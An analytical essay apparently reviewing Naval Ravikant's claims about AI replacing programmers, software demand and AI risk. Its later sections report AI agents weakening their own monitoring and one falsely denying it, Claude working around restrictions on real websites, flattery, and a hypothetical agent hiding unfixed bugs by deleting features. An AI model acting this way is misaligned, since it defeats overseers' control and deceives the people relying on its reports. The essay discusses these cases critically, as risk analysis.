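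The original took six to nine years of engineers' work. Apart from cost, Ravikant preferred the new way because he could ask an agent to move an icon left, then right, then back again on nothing but a gut feeling, which he said you can't ask of a team. Claude also goes through his users' bug reports every day and writes fixes, which he accepts or rejects.

This is impressive, but the comparison overstates what the agents did. Ravikant had already spent about a year, at other people's expense, working out what he wanted Airchat to be, and the new version was still in progress when he described it. He also warned that vibe-coded apps may have security holes and be hard to scale. He said anyone who wanted to serve a lot of users should hire "real engineers" and would probably have to rewrite the whole app.

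Even so, Airchat fits poorly with Ravikant's tweet that AI would help programmers replace everyone else. AI helped Ravikant, an investor who had stopped programming decades ago, do without eight or nine programmers, at least until the app has to scale.

He expected that last protection to disappear soon too. In the same April episode he said that pure software was "uninvestable", partly because agents would "probably be building scalable software with good architecture" within a year or less. Two months earlier, he had given good architecture as one of his main reasons for wanting an engineer. This forecast is more precise than most of his, and it can be checked in April 2027. DeepMind's 88% suggests that agents had not yet reached that point in October.

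Ravikant's term "uninvestable" describes software as an investment and doesn't imply that people will stop writing it. If anyone can copy a program cheaply, its owner can't charge much for it, however useful it is. Hospitals and banks may still pay people to build and maintain their systems. But venture capital pays a lot of programmers' salaries, so whether investors agree with Ravikant matters to programmers too.

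By June Ravikant was asking whether pure software engineering was "an obsolete thing", and he thought training AI models might be the new software engineering. Even as a question, this was a long way from his "absolutely not" less than four months earlier. The evidence had changed quickly, and he deserves some credit for changing his view with it, although he didn't mention that he had.

### How much more software the world would have to want

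In February Ravikant estimated that a programmer with "a fleet of AIs" was five to ten times as productive as before. Suppose 100 programmers write all the software customers will pay for. If each can now produce five times as much, 20 can do the existing work, and all 100 keep their jobs only if customers want five times as much software. If demand only triples, 60 keep their jobs. With a tenfold rise in productivity, demand would have to rise tenfold to keep all 100 employed.

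Demand will grow somewhat because software gets cheaper. If competition makes sellers pass on the whole saving, the price falls to a fifth. With a price elasticity of demand of e, customers then buy 5^e times as much software, and the number of programmers changes by a factor of 5^(e − 1). With an elasticity of 1, customers buy five times as much and all 100 jobs remain. With 0.5, they buy about 2.2 times as much and 45 jobs remain. With 1.5, they buy about 11 times as much and there is work for 224 programmers.

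So if we read the tweet as a promise about jobs, it assumes an elasticity of at least 1. History offers some support for this. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* points out that earlier tools also spared programmers a lot of work, and that as software became cheaper to make, demand grew and there were more programmers than ever. But American farms produce far more than they did in 1900 with far fewer workers, because people can only eat so much.

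In June Ravikant stated this assumption outright. "Basic economics", he said, shows that "when productivity is higher, you're wealthier and you hire more people, not fewer". That may hold for the whole economy, but it isn't true of every occupation. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, answered the worry more carefully in the same conversation. If two people can design a jet engine instead of a thousand, he said, the other 998 can design different jet engines. For all of them to do so, there would have to be demand for 500 engine designs instead of one. Rauch's broader prediction, a very large number of very small companies doing all sorts of things, is easier to believe.

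Demand for software could also grow faster than demand for programmers. With earlier tools, someone who wanted a program usually had to hire a person who knew how to use the tools. Ravikant wanted a workout app and got one without hiring anyone. In June he guessed that the share of people writing code had risen from 0.01% to perhaps 1%. The first figure is far too low, since it would mean fewer than a million programmers worldwide, but he is right that many of the new coders aren't professionals. If demand for software grew fivefold, they and their agents could do a good part of the extra work.

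He sometimes avoids this problem by calling them programmers too. In February he said that thanks to AI, "everybody can be a software engineer". By that definition AI can't replace programmers, but only because everyone has become one, which doesn't help people who used to earn a salary from programming.

The measured gains are smaller than five- to tenfold. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. The developers may have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the reversal rate suggests that they weren't simply submitting bad code.

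MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a finding by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. If finished software is the right measure, demand needs to grow by only about 30% to keep everyone employed, which is much easier than fivefold. But the download figures cast doubt on the assumption that customers will take whatever programmers can make. Ravikant partly expected this. "There is no demand for average," he said in February, and he thought the best app would take nearly all of each market.

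### Juniors, seniors and coding schools

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. We'd expect this if AI was doing the work companies used to give beginners, and it is close to what Dorsey predicted in 2020.

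AI wasn't the only cause of the weak market. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Job advertisements for developers began to fall that spring, months before ChatGPT came out. By July 2025 the job site Indeed had over a third fewer technology vacancies than in early 2020. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to allow for such shocks by comparing workers within the same firms, and the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still did worse. These figures predate the agents that impressed Ravikant, so they probably understate what AI can now do to entry-level work.

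The coding schools Ravikant recommended did well for a few years before they declined. Someone who took his advice in 2019 could have done very well, but someone who took it in 2023 probably didn't. Codesmith, one of the better-known boot camps, reported that 83% of its part-time students from late 2021 found technical jobs within six months, but only 37% of those from 2023 did. In December 2024 the education company 2U, which ran boot camps for many universities, said it would stop offering them.

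Ravikant describes AI's effect on beginners cheerfully. In June he said that junior engineers "basically got a promotion to senior engineer" while agents took over junior engineering, and that you could describe paralegals as fired or as promoted to senior lawyers, though these are very different outcomes. The promotion is real for a junior engineer who already has a job and is good with agents, and Rauch said his company was still hiring such people. A graduate who can't get a first job doesn't get the promotion, and also misses the years of practice in which engineers have usually learned to spot a leaky abstraction.

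## Whether AI is dangerous

In 2019 Ravikant agreed with the pessimists that general AI could end the human species, but he wasn't alarmed because he thought it was far away.

He has since become much less sure about the timing. In February 2025 he said he didn't think anyone knew how to build general AI. In May 2026, in his *‘Nothing Ever Happens’ Is Over*, he said "I don't know" about whether we would get there. He called current models' intelligence "jagged", said they were bad at combining pictures with text, and thought they lacked a good model of the world, meaning the ability to predict the results of their actions and adjust when they were wrong. These are reasons to think that general AI hasn't arrived, but not that it is a century away. He was still fairly calm, and his reasons are now mostly about alignment and people.

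### The alignment dilemma

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Ravikant has dismissed it in two short posts, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces without dates, so it isn't clear which came first. In one, Ravikant presents a dilemma, which we can set out in steps:

1. Every AI either is a general AI or isn't.
2. A general AI can't be aligned "any more than a human can".
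3. Any other AI "can be trivially controlled" and so doesn't need alignment.
4. Therefore alignment is either hopeless or unnecessary.

He leaves the reader to infer the fourth step. It doesn't follow from the second, because humans can be aligned to a considerable degree. Upbringing, law and dependence on other people keep most of us from robbing our neighbours. Most safety researchers would be delighted with a general AI that was as well aligned as a decent person.

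But these methods work partly because people are weak. A thief needs sleep, can go to prison, and is outnumbered. People who escape such limits, such as dictators, often behave much worse. A general AI might escape them too, and there could be many copies of it. Suppose any one mind has a 1% chance of turning against everyone else. Among 1,000 people who decide independently, about ten will turn, leaving about 990 to stop them. If 1,000 copies of one model all act alike, there is a 99% chance that none of them turns and a 1% chance that they all do. The main assumption here is that copies act alike, and Ravikant himself says that ten copies of a model are like ten people with the same brain.

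If a general AI can't be aligned, that is a reason to worry. Someone who believed this and expected general AI soon would have a good case for not building it.

A follower of David Deutsch has a better reply. On Deutsch's view, a general AI would be a universal explainer, and therefore a person, so we could argue with it and it could see that it was wrong. The view also implies that we ought to treat it as we treat other people, and that trying to fix its aims in advance would be a kind of slavery, which might give it a good reason to rebel. The moral point is serious, but an AI could understand an argument without acting on it, just as many human tyrants have understood why their subjects objected and carried on. The reply also contradicts Ravikant's claim that the problem is hopeless. If good treatment and argument would make a general AI safe, they are a method of alignment, and we'd want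 to know how well they work before relying on them.

In the other post Ravikant writes, "Aligning AI is impossible because aligning the humans building AI is impossible." But getting an AI to do what anybody intends is a separate problem from choosing whose intentions it should follow. He is right that somebody has to make that choice, and that AI's builders disagree with each other and with the public. Their disagreement doesn't make the first problem impossible, just as engineers with opposite politics can build a bridge that stands up. Failing to solve it would be bad for the builders and the public, whatever their views.

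### Whether lesser AIs are easy to control

The third step of the dilemma is the easiest to test, because it is about machines that already exist. It was doubtful even before AI agents. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Although the program was not a general intelligence, it spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines before others could stop it.

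By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

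Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The companies were judging their own products, though nothing in these reports suggests a catastrophe. Ravikant could say that cutting off an agent's internet access is the kind of trivial control he had in mind. But customers buy agents to act on real websites and files, and an agent without access to them is much less useful. Controlling an agent while it works is harder, and the companies with the most experience haven't managed it reliably.

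He could also say that these agents count as general AI, but then his second step implies that they can't be aligned. Both cases are worrying, and he can't be sure which will apply to the next model, since he says he doesn't know whether we'll get to general AI.

### Regulation and the companies in front

Ravikant discussed AI policy on the *All-In* podcast in February 2025, just after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. According to Speak's machine transcript of the episode, *JD Vance’s AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, Ravikant praised the speech, agreed that governments shouldn't regulate AI, and said, "I'm not an AI doomer." He compared fear of AI to a religion that keeps returning in new forms, and gave climate change, asteroids and COVID-19 as earlier versions.

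He also accused the leading AI companies of wanting to "pull up the ladder behind them". He thought they sincerely believed in the risks but had a motive to do so, because strict rules would keep competitors out. Strict rules can have that effect. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends a thousandth of it, while a startup with ten employees probably closes. A rule that applies only to the largest models avoids much of this problem, so the force of his objection depends on the particular law. Ravikant also has a motive to find AI safe, because his new company, as he said on the same podcast, "cannot exist without AI".

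Ravikant's best argument was that AI companies are inconsistent. They describe AI, he said, as too dangerous to release as open source, meaning as models that anybody can download and run, but not too dangerous for a private company to own. If they were building something like nuclear weapons, nobody would want one company to own it. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it is a better argument for public control of dangerous AI than for no regulation.

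Ravikant said his real fear was of what "a very small number of people who control AI" would do to everyone else for their own good. He wanted AI to be open and widely distributed. But he also said that training depends on huge clusters of computers, which favours a few large companies, and that it wasn't clear how a decentralised model could compete. By May 2026 he agreed with the conventional wisdom that two to four companies would dominate. So by his own account, a free market is heading towards the outcome he fears most, and he hasn't explained what would stop it.

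David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on the podcast that AI would happen anyway, because China or somebody else would build it if America didn't. Ravikant agreed strongly and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had responded to limits on its supply of chips by making its models more efficient. His argument is a good objection to one country stopping AI development alone, but a much weaker one to safety tests that delay a release by a few weeks. It also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a dangerous technology can be hard to stop.

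### The argument from selection

A year later, in the February 2026 episode of the Naval Podcast, Ravikant gave a reason to expect AI to be safe. He said that an AI runs only if somebody finds it useful. Useful models get used more and their makers build more like them, so in his view a kind of natural selection favors AIs that do what people want. He compared a malicious AI to a dog whose owner has trained it to attack. "So I don't really worry about unaligned AI," he concluded. "I worry about unaligned humans with AI."

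This is a better argument than the dilemma, because companies do compete to make models that customers like, and a model that regularly ruined its users' work would lose customers. But dogs are an awkward comparison, because people have bred them for usefulness for thousands of years and some still bite their owners, though nobody trained them to.

Selection favours whatever users reward, and users can reward only what they notice. Ravikant himself says that AIs flatter people because "that's what most people want", and he had noticed that his coding agent would apologise for a sound fix if he called it a hack, which flattered him but did not help him.

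The gap can lead users to choose the worse product. For example, an honest agent might fix 70 bugs out of 100 and report that it couldn't fix the other 30. A second agent might fix 60 and hide the other 40, perhaps by removing the features that had the bugs. A user who catches only ten of the hidden bugs would count 30 failures for the honest agent and ten for the second, and keep paying for the second. An expert would catch more of them, but most users aren't experts, and the work is getting harder to check.

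The demand for useful agents can also encourage the behaviour in the 2026 disclosures. An agent that works around obstacles finishes more tasks and is less annoying than one that stops at each of them. Selecting agents for finishing tasks therefore favours those that persist, even when they should stop. They don't need desires or a survival instinct to do this, so Ravikant's observation that AIs lack both is little reassurance.

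Market competition also corrects failures. This works well for small, frequent errors, because customers leave and the company fixes the product. But a rare disaster may do its damage before anybody has a reason to switch to a competitor.

### People with AI

Ravikant's worry about "unaligned humans" fits the events of 2026 much better than his dismissal of alignment does. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

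According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52. Many of the breaches, though probably not all, involved AI. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

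In the cases the companies disclosed, agents acting against instructions did nothing on this scale. For someone deciding in February which of the two would cause more trouble by December, Ravikant's view was the better choice.

But misuse makes Ravikant's policy views harder to reconcile. In February 2025 he feared that too few people would control AI, and he saw open models as the remedy. By May 2026 he also feared what would happen when nearly everyone had it. According to the British centre, attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

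In May, Ravikant said he thought drones would let anybody kill a person they hated. He also said that very few people in the past had both the expertise and the access to make a biological weapon. He called it "a pretty scary thought" that AI would spread that ability, just as vibe coding had spread programming.

Ravikant said the number of people able to make a biological weapon had increased "hundreds of thousands of times", which can't be right. If only 1,000 people could make one before, more than 100 million could do so now. His comparison with vibe coding exaggerates the danger, because programming needs only a computer, while making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A much smaller increase would still be serious. If one person in 100,000 would use such a weapon, an increase from 1,000 to 100,000 people able to make one would raise the expected number of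 attackers from 0.01 to one.

Ravikant hoped the same AIs would help to design vaccines and treatments. What worried him was that medical regulation would slow the defenders down, and he wanted researchers to have more patient data and volunteers to have the right to try unproven therapies. He has a point about delay. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. (He also said the vaccines weren't very effective, although they greatly reduced deaths.)

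Faster trials would help, but factories would still have to make billions of doses while the disease spread. It would be better to stop the attacker earlier, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences, or by requiring AI companies to test what their models will help with. Both measures are regulation, but Ravikant treated regulation as an obstacle to the defence and didn't discuss how it could hinder an attacker.

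### Why the risk has been low so far

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. This reasoning doesn't support Ravikant, though he could cite the conclusion. If selection for usefulness had made the models trustworthy, METR should have been able to rely on their behaviour, and it couldn't. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker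 than public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

Models' limited capability won't be reassuring for long. At the rate METR reports, their time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year. That doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, but a judgement about the models of July 2026 is little guide to those of July 2027.

The review also weakens the case that catastrophe is close. METR looked at the evidence, including some that the public hasn't seen, and agreed that the risk was low.

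### Anxiety, understanding and optimism

Ravikant is less frightened of AI than some people, and in the February 2026 episode he said that anxiety about it comes from "not knowing what the thing is or how it works". He recommended using it, studying how it works, and learning where to trust it and where to be suspicious. This is sensible advice for somebody who has only read headlines, because watching a coding agent spend an hour on the wrong bug will probably make them less worried about an imminent AI takeover.

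Ravikant's argument doesn't explain why people who build AI are worried. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Those executives had companies to promote, as Ravikant could point out, but Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google that same month so he could speak freely about the dangers. Ravikant had also told the *All-In* hosts that the leading companies "genuinely believe" there is a safety risk.

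Examining an AI system's internal workings doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody fully understands the programs that training produces. OpenAI couldn't satisfactorily explain why the agents it had built weakened their own monitoring.

By May he conceded that people who keep predicting doom "might be right", which he hadn't allowed on *All-In*, but he said they weren't helping and weren't the people you would want beside you in a foxhole. He thought doom was easier to imagine than progress, because optimism takes creativity. He said that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined most of today's jobs, and that every decade of his life had brought a new catastrophe that was supposed to end the world. He recommended being "irrationally optimistic", as "the only way out of this anyway".

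Ravikant is right that forecasts are too gloomy because people find it hard to imagine jobs and inventions that don't exist yet. But the record of failed predictions of doom is weaker evidence than it looks, since no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction. He also acknowledged that a worse virus than COVID-19, or a nuclear war, could have gone very badly.

People have also prevented some predicted catastrophes by acting on the warnings. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the warning, but governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer is now recovering.
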